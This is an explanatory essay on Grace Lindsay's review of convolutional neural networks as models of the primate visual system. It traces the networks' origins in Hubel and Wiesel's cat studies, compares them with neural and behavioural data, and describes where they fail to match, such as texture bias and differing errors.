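# Grace Lindsay's review of convolutional neural networks as models of the visual system

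## What the review is and what it claims

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are layered programs for recognising images. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image and passes the results to further layers. Engineers based the basic design on mid-twentieth-century studies of the visual cortex, and neuroscientists later adopted CNNs as a model of how people and other primates recognise objects. Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reviews the case for using them this way.

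When she wrote the review, Grace Lindsay was a research fellow at University College London, in a post shared between the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. She had previously built models of attention for her doctorate at Columbia University, according to the Simons Foundation's *Grace Lindsay, Ph.D*. She had already discussed much of the review's subject in a blog post, which the host of the podcast Brain Inspired recommended after interviewing her in September 2018. The review came out as a preprint in January 2020, and the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* published it in 2021 (volume 33, issue 10). Most of the review's comparisons between networks and brains date from 2014 to 2019.

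Lindsay set out to show strategies for using CNNs to gain insight into biological vision. She did not aim to survey CNNs themselves or to cover every use of deep learning in vision research. In her view, a model lets researchers test an intuition directly, run experiments in which they control and measure every detail, and apply mathematics that they cannot apply to living tissue. The experiments in the review mostly illustrate those uses.

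### From the cat's cortex to the Neocognitron

Signals from the eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and reach the primary visual cortex, or V1. The ventral stream, a chain of areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), supports object recognition. Cells in IT respond to complex things such as faces, and many keep responding when the face moves or changes size. This combination is hard to achieve because a cell must respond differently to two faces that form similar images on the retina, yet respond similarly to two views of one face that form very different images.

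The first part of an answer came from *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962). Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in 40 anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of their 303 cells as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field, the region where light can change its firing, consists of side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory strips. Some simple cells have only two strips, and the best stationary stimulus for them is an edge between light and dark that falls exactly on the line between the strips. Shifting or tilting the edge slightly usually weakens the response greatly.

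The other 70 cells were "complex". One of them fired to a vertical edge with its bright side on the left, anywhere across a region about 16 degrees of visual angle long. Its response depended on the edge's orientation but hardly on its exact position. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from a set of simple cells that all have the same orientation but have their boundaries staggered across the region. An edge anywhere in the region excites some of the simple cells, which makes the complex cell fire. They also speculated that complex cells might converge on higher-order cells, which could respond to a whole form despite shifts in its position. They warned, however, that their wiring diagrams were "obviously tentative and should not be interpreted literally".

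Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a working program in *Neocognitron* (1980). He reasoned that a network able to recognise patterns as people do would give a powerful clue to how the brain does it. The Neocognitron has S-cells, named after simple cells, and C-cells, named after complex cells. The S-cells lie in flat sheets, and every cell in a sheet applies the same input weights at a different place in the image. A C-cell takes input from a small neighbourhood of one sheet and responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell there does. The C-cells feed another layer of S-cells, and the pattern repeats until each C-cell in the last layer covers the whole image.

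Fukushima's network learned without labels. When he showed it a pattern, the most active S-cells strengthened the inputs that had driven them, and the network made the same change to every other cell in the same sheet. After enough repetitions, each pattern, wherever it appeared in the image, activated one C-cell in the last layer. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses keep identical weights. He also acknowledged evidence against Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy in its original form, including direct connections from the lateral geniculate nucleus to complex cells, and kept the hierarchy only as a sketch of the main flow of information.

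By the 1990s there were many such hierarchical models. One of the best known is HMAX ("Hierarchical Model and X"), from 1999, in which a complex cell (C-cell) outputs the maximum of its inputs rather than their sum. Suppose four simple cells feed one complex cell. A cluttered image that excites each simple cell to 0.25 gives a sum of 1, and so does a clean edge that excites only one of them, to 1. The maximum, however, is 0.25 for the cluttered image and 1 for the edge. Researchers could show such models the same pictures they showed people, and Lindsay reports that the models corresponded to roughly the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of human visual processing.

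### How a convolutional network works

A row of five pixels is enough to show the three operations that a modern CNN repeats. If 0 is dark and 1 is light, the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 contains one edge. The filter is a pair of weights, (−1, +1).

*Convolution* slides the filter along the row. At each position it multiplies the two pixels underneath by the two weights and adds the products, which here means subtracting the left pixel from the right one. The outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 marks where dark turns to light. The grid of outputs from one filter across a whole image is called a feature map, and it is the equivalent of Fukushima's sheet of S-cells.

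*Rectification* replaces every negative output with zero, much as a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero. It changes nothing here, but it sets the response to zero on a row that goes from light to dark.

*Max-pooling* keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling 0, 1, 0, 0 in pairs gives 1, 0.

Now move the edge one step to the left. The filter output changes and the pooled output does not:

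| Row of pixels | After convolution | After rectification | After pooling in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 (edge one step left) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 (edge one step right) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 (light to dark) | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The four filter positions behave like four simple cells with staggered receptive fields, and each pooled value behaves like a complex cell that tolerates a small shift. The tolerance ends when the edge moves into the next pair, as it does after a step to the right in the third row. Stacking these operations makes receptive fields larger. A single filter output depends on two pixels, a pooled value depends on three, and a unit further up that takes both pooled values as input covers the entire row.

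In a real network, the filters are two-dimensional and each layer has many of them. Filters in later layers take input from all the feature maps of the layer below, so they can detect combinations of edges, then parts of objects. After several rounds come "fully connected" layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The last layer has one unit for each category the network can recognise. In his lecture slides, the computer scientist Yann LeCun labels convolution "simple cells" and pooling "complex cells", and presents the Neocognitron, the convolutional network and HMAX as members of one family.

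The same slides raise the question of where the filters come from. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) had the network learn them from labelled examples. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct label, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The team had 9,298 handwritten digits from the US mail, trained the network on 7,291 and tested it on the other 2,007. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* gives the success rate as 95%.

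Progress on photographs took much longer. The turning point was AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN from 2012 with 60 million adjustable parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes training it to sort 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17.0% of test images, a far lower error rate than earlier methods had.

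Lindsay draws the strong conclusion from AlexNet that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system were capable of supporting vision all along, and had lacked only suitable learning algorithms and data. This is a claim about sufficiency, since AlexNet showed that a stack of simple-cell and complex-cell operations can recognise objects but left open whether the cortex uses the same steps.

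### The claim that CNNs are mechanistic models

Lindsay's central claim uses a distinction that the neuroscientist Kendrick Kay published in 2018. A functional model is meant only to produce the same outputs as a system when given the same inputs, while a mechanistic model is also meant to use components that parallel the system's physical components. A program that labelled photographs exactly as people do would be a good functional model of human object recognition, however it worked internally. It would be a good mechanistic model only if its components also corresponded to parts of the brain.

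Lindsay treats CNNs as mechanistic models. Beyond an overall match in outputs, she writes, "subparts of a CNN are intended to match subparts of the visual system", and she says she will both assume this and argue for it. She proposes that normalising the image and splitting it into three colour channels corresponds to some of the retina's work, and that each bundle of convolution, rectification and pooling approximates one visual area, usually V1, V2, V4 or IT. She matches the feature maps to the map-like layout of those areas, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene.

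The matches between CNN layers and visual areas and between CNN operations and cell types are both coarse, and Lindsay accepts that CNNs leave out much of the biology. For instance, the cortex has no known way of copying one set of weights to every position. In her view, missing detail makes a model abstract but not necessarily poor.

Kay's definition classifies models by what they are intended to do, so a CNN can qualify as mechanistic and still be wrong about the brain. Kay himself was more reserved about how to classify such networks. In *Principles for models of neural information processing*, the preprint of the paper Lindsay cites, Kay and Weiner (2017) called deep neural networks promising but held that substantial work remained to clarify what type of explanation they provide. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), a philosophical defence of the mechanistic reading, likens the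 mapping between a model and a brain to the mappings that neuroscientists already make between the brains of different animals.

### Why built-in resemblance does not count

If a CNN can be mechanistic and wrong, we need evidence to tell good models from bad ones. Lindsay does not count the network's simple-cell and complex-cell stages, its growing receptive fields, or its naming of objects as evidence, because designers put them there. As in the row of pixels, pooling produces shift tolerance and stacking produces larger receptive fields, whatever the cortex does. The designers were also copying a hypothesis about the cortex, one that Hubel and Wiesel had called tentative and that Fukushima knew to be incomplete.

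A CNN gains support as a model only when it matches the visual system in "additional, non-engineered ways". Researchers put certain assumptions into the model, and Lindsay expects further features of the data to follow without being built in. The natural place to look for them is in what training produces. Engineers choose the number of layers and the size of the filters, but training sets AlexNet's 60 million values. If units with those values respond to pictures as cells in V4 or IT do, the resemblance is informative, and Lindsay's review reports many such resemblances. The case is stronger because the engineers who built the successful networks were trying to raise scores on image benchmarks and had no interest in matching a brain.

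The same rule disqualifies some behavioural evidence. A CNN with high accuracy on ImageNet matches human behaviour better than earlier models did, but it was trained to be accurate. Lindsay argues that mistakes are more informative, because there are many ways to misclassify an image and only one way to classify it correctly.

The rule is good, but it is harder to apply than it looks because a match can be engineered to varying degrees. Some researchers train networks directly on neural recordings, so a fit to similar recordings is the goal. Others compare dozens of architectures and keep the one that best predicts brain activity. Because they selected that network for its match, the match counts for less than it would in a network chosen for other reasons, even though nobody designed it by hand.

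Lindsay does not apply such a strict standard throughout. In her conclusion, she quotes a 2007 perspective article that described building a working recognition system as a particularly effective measure of success in understanding object recognition, and she calls CNNs a success by that measure. A network could meet this functional measure without having any part that corresponds to anything in the brain, so her verdict gives little support to the mechanistic claim.

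### Three ways to learn from a model

The body of the review describes three things a modeller can do with a CNN. The first is to validate it by showing the same images to the network and to an animal or a person, then comparing the responses. The modeller can compare neural activity, by measuring how well the activity of the network's units predicts that of real neurons, or behaviour, by checking whether the network and a person confuse the same categories.

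The second is to vary the model by changing the training images, the architecture or the learning procedure, and see whether the fit to the brain gets better or worse. Done well, this can suggest why the visual system has a given feature. In one study that Lindsay cites, the modellers put a bottleneck in the early connections of a CNN to imitate the one at the optic nerve. Units in the early layers then responded to spots of light or dark, as cells in the retina do, and orientation tuning appeared only in later layers, much as it first appears in V1 in primates. An ordinary CNN usually has orientation filters in its first layer, so the bottleneck may explain the order found in primates.

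The third is to probe a trained network, using either neuroscientists' usual methods or ones that are impossible in a brain. Researchers can delete single units and measure the damage, or calculate exactly how each unit affects the final answer. Studies of both kinds found that how strongly a unit responds to a category is a poor guide to how much it contributes to recognising that category. Lindsay thinks this should make neuroscientists more cautious about inferring what a cell does from what it responds to. But she says findings from a CNN may carry over to biological vision if researchers believe that the CNN has passed validation. Even then, she expects progress only from alternating between the two, using results from the network to guide the next laboratory experiment and results from that experiment to guide the next network.

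## Where the networks match the visual system

To validate a CNN, researchers need to quantify how closely it agrees with a brain. The neural studies in Lindsay's review mostly do this in one of two ways.

### Two measures of agreement

Neural predictivity treats a recorded neuron as a weighted sum of network units. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to the network, take the activity of the units in one layer as a list of features, and fit the equation

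response = w·features + b

where w contains one weight per unit and b is a constant. They choose w and b using some of the images, then score the predictions on images they held back. Without held-back images the score would mean little, because an equation with a thousand adjustable weights can reproduce a few hundred responses whatever the features are. The network itself stays fixed throughout.

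Even a perfect model would miss some of the variation in a neuron's responses, since the response to the same image differs from one showing to the next. Researchers repeat images to estimate this variability, which sets the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. If 80% of the variance in a neuron's recorded responses is repeatable and a model accounts for 40% of the total variance, the model has explained half of the explainable variance.

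Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can do without the fitting step. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how different the two responses are across a whole population of neurons. They do the same for the units of a network, then correlate the two lists. Suppose the images are two faces and a chair, and 0 means identical responses:

| Pair of images | Difference in the brain | Difference in the network |
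|---|---|---|
| Face A and face B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Face A and chair | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Face B and chair | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Subtracting each column's mean, multiplying the two results in each row, and adding the products gives 0.293. Dividing by 0.315, the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, gives a correlation of about 0.93. In both systems, the faces are close together and the chair is far from either. The systems differ in which face is further from the chair, and that one swap lowers the rank correlation, which some studies prefer, to 0.5. Real studies use many more pairs, so a single swap hardly matters.

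Lindsay sees advantages in each method. RSA compares whole populations and works on any kind of response, including behaviour, while regression can give more weight to the features that matter for a particular neuron. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the two can disagree. Two networks have learned the same edge detectors, but most of one network's units detect a single orientation. Regression can correct this imbalance by changing the weights, but RSA without fitting counts it as a mismatch.

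### Better recognisers predicted neurons better

Much of the renewed interest in neural networks among neuroscientists goes back to *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The team recorded from two awake macaques, at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The 5,760 test images showed realistic 3D models of objects from eight categories, such as faces, cars and chairs, on unrelated backgrounds and with large changes in position, size and viewing angle. The team showed each image for 100 milliseconds and counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared.

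Before testing any large network, Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small CNNs with one to three layers and random filter weights. The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers, the size of the receptive fields and the type of pooling. The team drew 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 by searching for accuracy at sorting objects into categories, and found 1,876 by searching for the ability to predict neural responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). In all three groups, networks whose outputs allowed more accurate sorting tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the search for accuracy. The most accurate networks from that search predicted IT responses as well as the networks selected for predicting them.

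This comes close to being the unengineered match Lindsay asks for, because the search for accuracy used no neural data. It also went further than comparing one network with one brain by suggesting that the two may match because pressure to recognise objects shaped both.

The team then searched for a more powerful network, using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. The resulting network had four layers and 1,250 output units. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The older HMAX model explained IT responses no better than a model of V2 did. In V4, the new network's third layer explained 51.7% of the explainable variance, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative.

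Yamins and colleagues compared the network with an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of every object's category, to test whether that knowledge alone would predict IT equally well. The ideal observer predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. So the network had captured something about the neurons beyond the category labels. However, it left about half of the explainable variance unexplained, and the evidence came from two animals.

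*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) extended the comparison to networks that engineers had built for image benchmarks, including AlexNet. The researchers measured how well a simple classifier could name the objects in 1,960 images from either the networks' activity or the neurons'. The best networks rivalled IT, and those that performed better also matched it better. The two papers share most of their authors and report the same numbers of recording sites, so the second is weak as an independent replication, but it does show that the match extended to networks from outside the team.

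### From early layers to late ones

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached a similar result with RSA in the same year. According to Lindsay, the later layers of a trained AlexNet matched monkey IT and several higher areas of the human visual system better than previous models did.

If a CNN is a mechanistic model, its layers should also match the visual areas in the right order. Yamins and colleagues found this order for two areas, with the top layer best predicting IT and the layer below it best predicting V4. Lindsay cites further studies that found the same order in people, using brain scans and magnetic recordings, and with video instead of still images. She also cites Cadena and colleagues (2019), who found that early-to-middle layers of trained CNNs predicted V1 better than traditional models of V1 did. This was a hard test because V1 was the area neuroscientists already modelled best.

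Recent work still finds that the order of network layers matches the order of visual areas. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, which averages over many vision models and eight people, finds that early visual cortex best matches shallow layers and a higher region at the side of the brain best matches the deepest. The macaque study *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks. In most of them V4 matched a later layer than V1 did, but both areas matched the same layer in the untrained network and in networks trained on a few tasks, such as solving jigsaws. Training therefore contributes to the ordering, which makes the ordering better evidence that the networks resemble the visual system than it would be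 if stacking layers were enough to produce it.

However, a model can predict these areas without the ordering. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks directly on brain scans of people's V1 to V4, and the representations the networks learned were not hierarchical. Kendrick Kay, whose definition of a mechanistic model Lindsay adopted, was on the team.

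Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a fitted CNN to design images that should make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, rather than to predict responses to existing images. They then showed the designed images to the animal. Lindsay reports that these images pushed neurons beyond their normal firing rates, although they looked unnatural and were unrelated to the network's training images. This is arguably the strongest neural evidence in the review, because a model that had only learned regularities in ordinary photographs would probably have failed this test.

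### What produces the match

A good score could come from a network's architecture, from its training, or from the final fit to the brain data. Storrs and colleagues tried to separate the three. They used RSA to compare nine CNNs, from 8 to 201 layers deep, with brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They tested each network with random weights and again after training on ImageNet.

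Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones. Adjusting the weight of each network's features and layers to fit the scans improved the match by a further 124% on images and people not used in the fitting. Training on ImageNet seems to give a network many of the right features in the wrong proportions, which is a problem for the idea that object recognition alone explains what IT is like.

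After training and fitting, all nine networks did equally well. Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared structure, a deep hierarchy of local filters with information flowing one way, matters more than their differences. Since all nine were convolutional, the study could not show whether another type of network would have done as well.

Other researchers give more credit to the architecture. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet with IT and concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights. Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that match the brain with random weights, and found some that beat trained classifiers on both regression and RSA. Those scores are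 weak evidence because the networks were selected for their match. The more interesting result is that the architectures selected to match late ventral areas became competitive at classification once trained. Yamins and colleagues had found the reverse in 2014, when networks they selected for recognition matched the brain. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner also studied untrained convolutional networks. In a commentary on that study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) wrote that structure alone can help explain the match.

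The disagreement shrinks when each visual area is considered separately. Leutengger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, compared four learning rules on identical architectures, using scans of three people, and found that an untrained network matched V1 as well as one trained by backpropagation. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch and measured how much training improved the match to each area. The improvement was smallest for V1, increased through V2 and V4, and was largest for IT. Convolution with random filters may account for much of a network's ability to predict V1, and learned features become more important further along the ventral stream.

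Networks can predict responses in the visual system without being trained on object recognition or any other visual task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to reproduce brain scans from areas that prefer faces, bodies, words or scenes. They predicted responses to new images about as well as the best task-trained networks. Because the networks were trained to produce this match, it does not support them as models in Lindsay's sense. But it does mean that when a task-trained network predicts a brain area's responses well, this does not prove that the area evolved for that task.

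### Accuracy stops helping

If better recognition brings a better match to the visual system, neuroscientists could get better models by waiting for engineers to improve the networks. Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, made it possible to track this relationship over time. It ranks networks by how well they predict primate neural and behavioural data. For V4 and IT, according to Gokce and Schrimpf, it fits a regression on 90% of the images, predicts responses to the other 10%, and repeats this ten times.

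The trend of 2014 did not last. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) plotted Brain-Score's IT results against ImageNet accuracy. The networks that best predicted IT at each level of accuracy explained more of the neural variance as accuracy rose, reaching roughly half at about 70% accuracy. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT less well.

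Brain-Score's IT benchmark uses the same recordings as the 2014 study, so the decline might have been a quirk of one dataset. Linsley and colleagues repeated the analysis using newer recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes, and hundreds of networks from a standard software library. The trend reversed in these data too. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley and Serre, one of those colleagues, had already argued in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) that accurate networks increasingly rely on different parts of an image than people do. When the group trained networks to use the regions that people had marked as important, the match to IT improved.

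Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau instead of a decline. They controlled the training of all their networks, which removes many of the differences between models that people download ready-made. Their fitted curve for the average neural score is

S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, and a score of 1 would be perfect. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 0.48. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 31% of the remaining distance to 0.48, but no amount takes the score past it. The curve for behaviour, by contrast, heads slowly towards 1. These are extrapolations from the networks they tested, and another kind of network or training data could have a higher limit.

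Results from human brain scans are more favourable. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models with scans of people viewing natural scenes and found a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and brain match, which leaves about 70% of the variation in match unexplained by accuracy. The study differs from the monkey work in species, recording method and measure of similarity, which involves no fitting to individual neurons. It also looks at all the models together, whereas the decline on Brain-Score concerns the best models at each accuracy. Both results can therefore be right, but higher accuracy is no longer a good reason to expect a model to predict neurons in monkey IT better.

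### Vision transformers

Lindsay recalled that some people dismissed the early matches between CNNs and the brain with the attitude that "obviously anything that does vision well will look like the brain". The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault quotes her in *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, an April 2021 post on xcorr that collects replies to his claim on Twitter that early visual processing is nothing like a CNN.

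The post then offers a counterexample, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information from each patch with information from every other, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. According to the post, vision transformers do well on ImageNet but are worse than CNNs at predicting single neurons, which strengthens the case that the brain's object recognition resembles a CNN in particular.

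That was a reasonable reading of the Brain-Score rankings in 2021, but later results do not support it. Gokce and Schrimpf found that vision transformers start with a poorer match than most CNNs but reach the same level with more training data. Linsley and colleagues found that the type of architecture did not explain differences in the match to IT among the most accurate networks they examined. In human data, Shen and colleagues found a slightly better match for transformers than for CNNs of equal accuracy. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compares six CNNs and two vision transformers with electrical recordings from the scalp. It finds no difference in the early and middle layers, but a better match for the transformers in the deepest layers. Two transformers are a small sample, but nothing in these studies suggests that well-trained CNNs generally match the brain better than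 transformers do.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, also obtained similar scores from CNNs and transformers, then looked for factors that do affect the match. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images, while varying its size, the amount of training and the type of image. Its layers lined up with the human visual hierarchy in roughly the same order as those of CNNs. Larger models and longer training improved the match. With 10 million images each, a model trained on everyday photographs also resembled the brain more than models trained on satellite images or microscope pictures of cells.

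These findings weaken the argument for convolution, since a network without it can reach the same scores. They only partly support the people Lindsay described. Different architectures match the visual system about equally well when they learn from similar pictures. But the ideal observer of 2014 had perfect knowledge of the categories and still predicted IT poorly, and EVA-02 recognises objects better than people do but is not an especially good model of IT.

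## Where the networks fail to match

Lindsay's review lists many flaws in CNNs as models of the visual system and treats them as directions for further research. They include the mistakes CNNs make, how the networks learn, and which parts of the biology they leave out. Researchers have since removed some of these mismatches and found new ones.

### Errors on single images

A network and a person may confuse the same kinds of object and still get different pictures wrong. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks and primates agree both on which objects they confuse and on which pictures they get wrong. They placed 3D models of 24 objects on unrelated backgrounds, varying position, size and orientation, and showed each picture for a tenth of a second. The viewer then chose which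 of two objects, such as a zebra or a dog, was in the picture. The researchers collected more than a million answers from 1,472 people online and five macaques.

The networks largely matched people in which objects they confused. For each of the 276 possible pairs, the team measured how hard the two objects were to tell apart, and correlated the pattern with the human one. They corrected for noise, so a perfect copy of the average person would score 1. Every CNN trained on ImageNet scored above 0.8, slightly higher than the monkeys' 0.77.

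The team then took ten images of each object and subtracted the object's average difficulty from each image's. This left only the differences in difficulty between images of the same object, such as two pictures of a camel. On this measure the monkeys scored 0.77 and a separate group of five people scored 0.96, but the most human-like network, Inception-v3, scored 0.62. Squaring these scores shows that the monkeys account for 59% of the explainable variance and the network for 38%.

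The researchers gave Inception-v3 a more retina-like input, changed the classifier that read out its answers, and retrained it on pictures like the test images, but none of these changes significantly improved its match to human behaviour. CNNs with very different architectures shared about 70% of the explainable variance in their deviations from human behaviour, while the object's size, position, pose and contrast accounted for only about 10%. Something common to these networks, in their design or their training, made them differ from primates in similar ways.

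Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, looked for the same problem in 52 newer and older models. They compared them with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Their measure, error consistency, allows for the agreement that two accurate viewers reach by chance. If two viewers are each right on 95% of images and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 95%, their error consistency is

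(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

where 0 means chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Even the best models agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another, according to Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*. Most of the models still agreed with each other.

Networks trained on more data often agreed more closely with people, though not on every set of images. The gap may therefore close with scale, as Gokce and Schrimpf's curve for behaviour also suggests.

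It is also unclear how closely a model of the ventral stream should match human answers, since some of them probably depend on knowledge that a model of vision alone should not be expected to have. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved more like networks trained to align images with language. The monkeys learned to separate indoor from outdoor scenes but could not generalise a rule that separated Eastern from Western cultural objects.

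### Degraded images

Lindsay reported that noise, blur and occlusion usually reduce a CNN's accuracy more than a person's. In one experiment described by Wichmann and Geirhos, people still picked the right one of 16 categories 50–60% of the time at a level of random noise that reduced three networks to about 6%, the rate expected from guessing. Training on one kind of degradation could make a network better than people at that kind, but it helped little with others. The evidence was already mixed. *Can deep neural networks rival human ability to generalize* (2018) tested changes such as shuffling and blurring, and found that ImageNet-trained models often matched or beat people on most of them.

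By 2021 the gap in accuracy had largely closed. The best models that Geirhos and colleagues tested did better than people on most of the 17 sets. The amount of training data had the largest effect. Ordinary CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images outperformed a small vision transformer trained on one million, despite the transformer's more advanced architecture. However, Wichmann and Geirhos note that no model came close to people on blurred images.

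This makes the networks better functional models. It is weaker evidence that they work the way human vision does, because people become robust without studying hundreds of millions of photographs, and the remaining difference in errors suggests that the networks process the images differently.

Wichmann and Geirhos describe two more weaknesses. Researchers searched for unusual viewpoints that would mislead a network, and on these views, which people recognise at once, the accuracy of most networks fell from 70–80% to below 20%. Networks also fail on adversarial images, in which changes too small for a person to notice make the network give a wrong answer, such as "crocodile" for a picture of bananas.

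### Texture and shape

Lindsay also reported that CNNs rely too much on texture. The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using a program that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

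The table counts only answers that named either the shape or the texture, and gives the share that named the shape. Answers that named neither were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

| Viewer | Followed shape | Followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

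The training images were a major cause of the networks' reliance on texture. The team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer identified the object. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 followed shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. A variant of the network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones. CNNs can therefore do well on ImageNet by learning local texture, but they can learn shape when texture isn't informative.

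Lindsay left open whether animals see well because they grow up with similarly varied images or because of something built in. An experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, which Wichmann and Geirhos describe, supports the second explanation. When learning new objects, people continued to prefer shape even though texture identified the objects more reliably, but the networks did not.

None of the 52 models tested in 2021 preferred shape as strongly as people do, though several came closer than the older CNNs. Networks trained on adversarial images were among the closest. More of this training made a network rely more on shape but handle other image changes worse, and turning the picture by 90 degrees halved its accuracy. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposed increasing shape bias by spacing out the values that max-pooling compares.

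### Learning without labels

No infant receives nearly as many labels as ImageNet contains. Networks that learn without labels would therefore be more believable models, but Lindsay wrote that they did not yet capture neural responses as well as supervised networks did.

That was already out of date. *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, a conference paper by Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019), had presented a CNN trained without labels that predicted V4 and IT somewhat better than the same architecture trained on categories. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for similar images more alike and the lists for other images less alike. Related "contrastive" methods alter one image in two ways, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to give the two versions similar lists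 and other images different ones.

The results depended on the training method. Networks that had learned to colour in grey photographs or to estimate depth predicted V4 well but not IT. Lindsay's statement was therefore right about much of the earlier work, but networks trained with contrastive learning did better.

A few months after her preprint, Zhuang and colleagues released a larger study, *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (2020; journal version 2021). They found that contrastive networks matched neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as the best supervised networks. They also trained networks on video from cameras worn by babies. According to *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, the neural match was weaker with this training but largely remained.

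Studies of people have found similar results. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* trained the same ResNet-50 architecture with and without labels, and found that the version trained without labels predicted brain activity equally well or slightly better in several visual areas. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* found units that responded most strongly to particular categories, such as faces, in networks trained without labels. Those networks predicted responses in the brain's face-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces.

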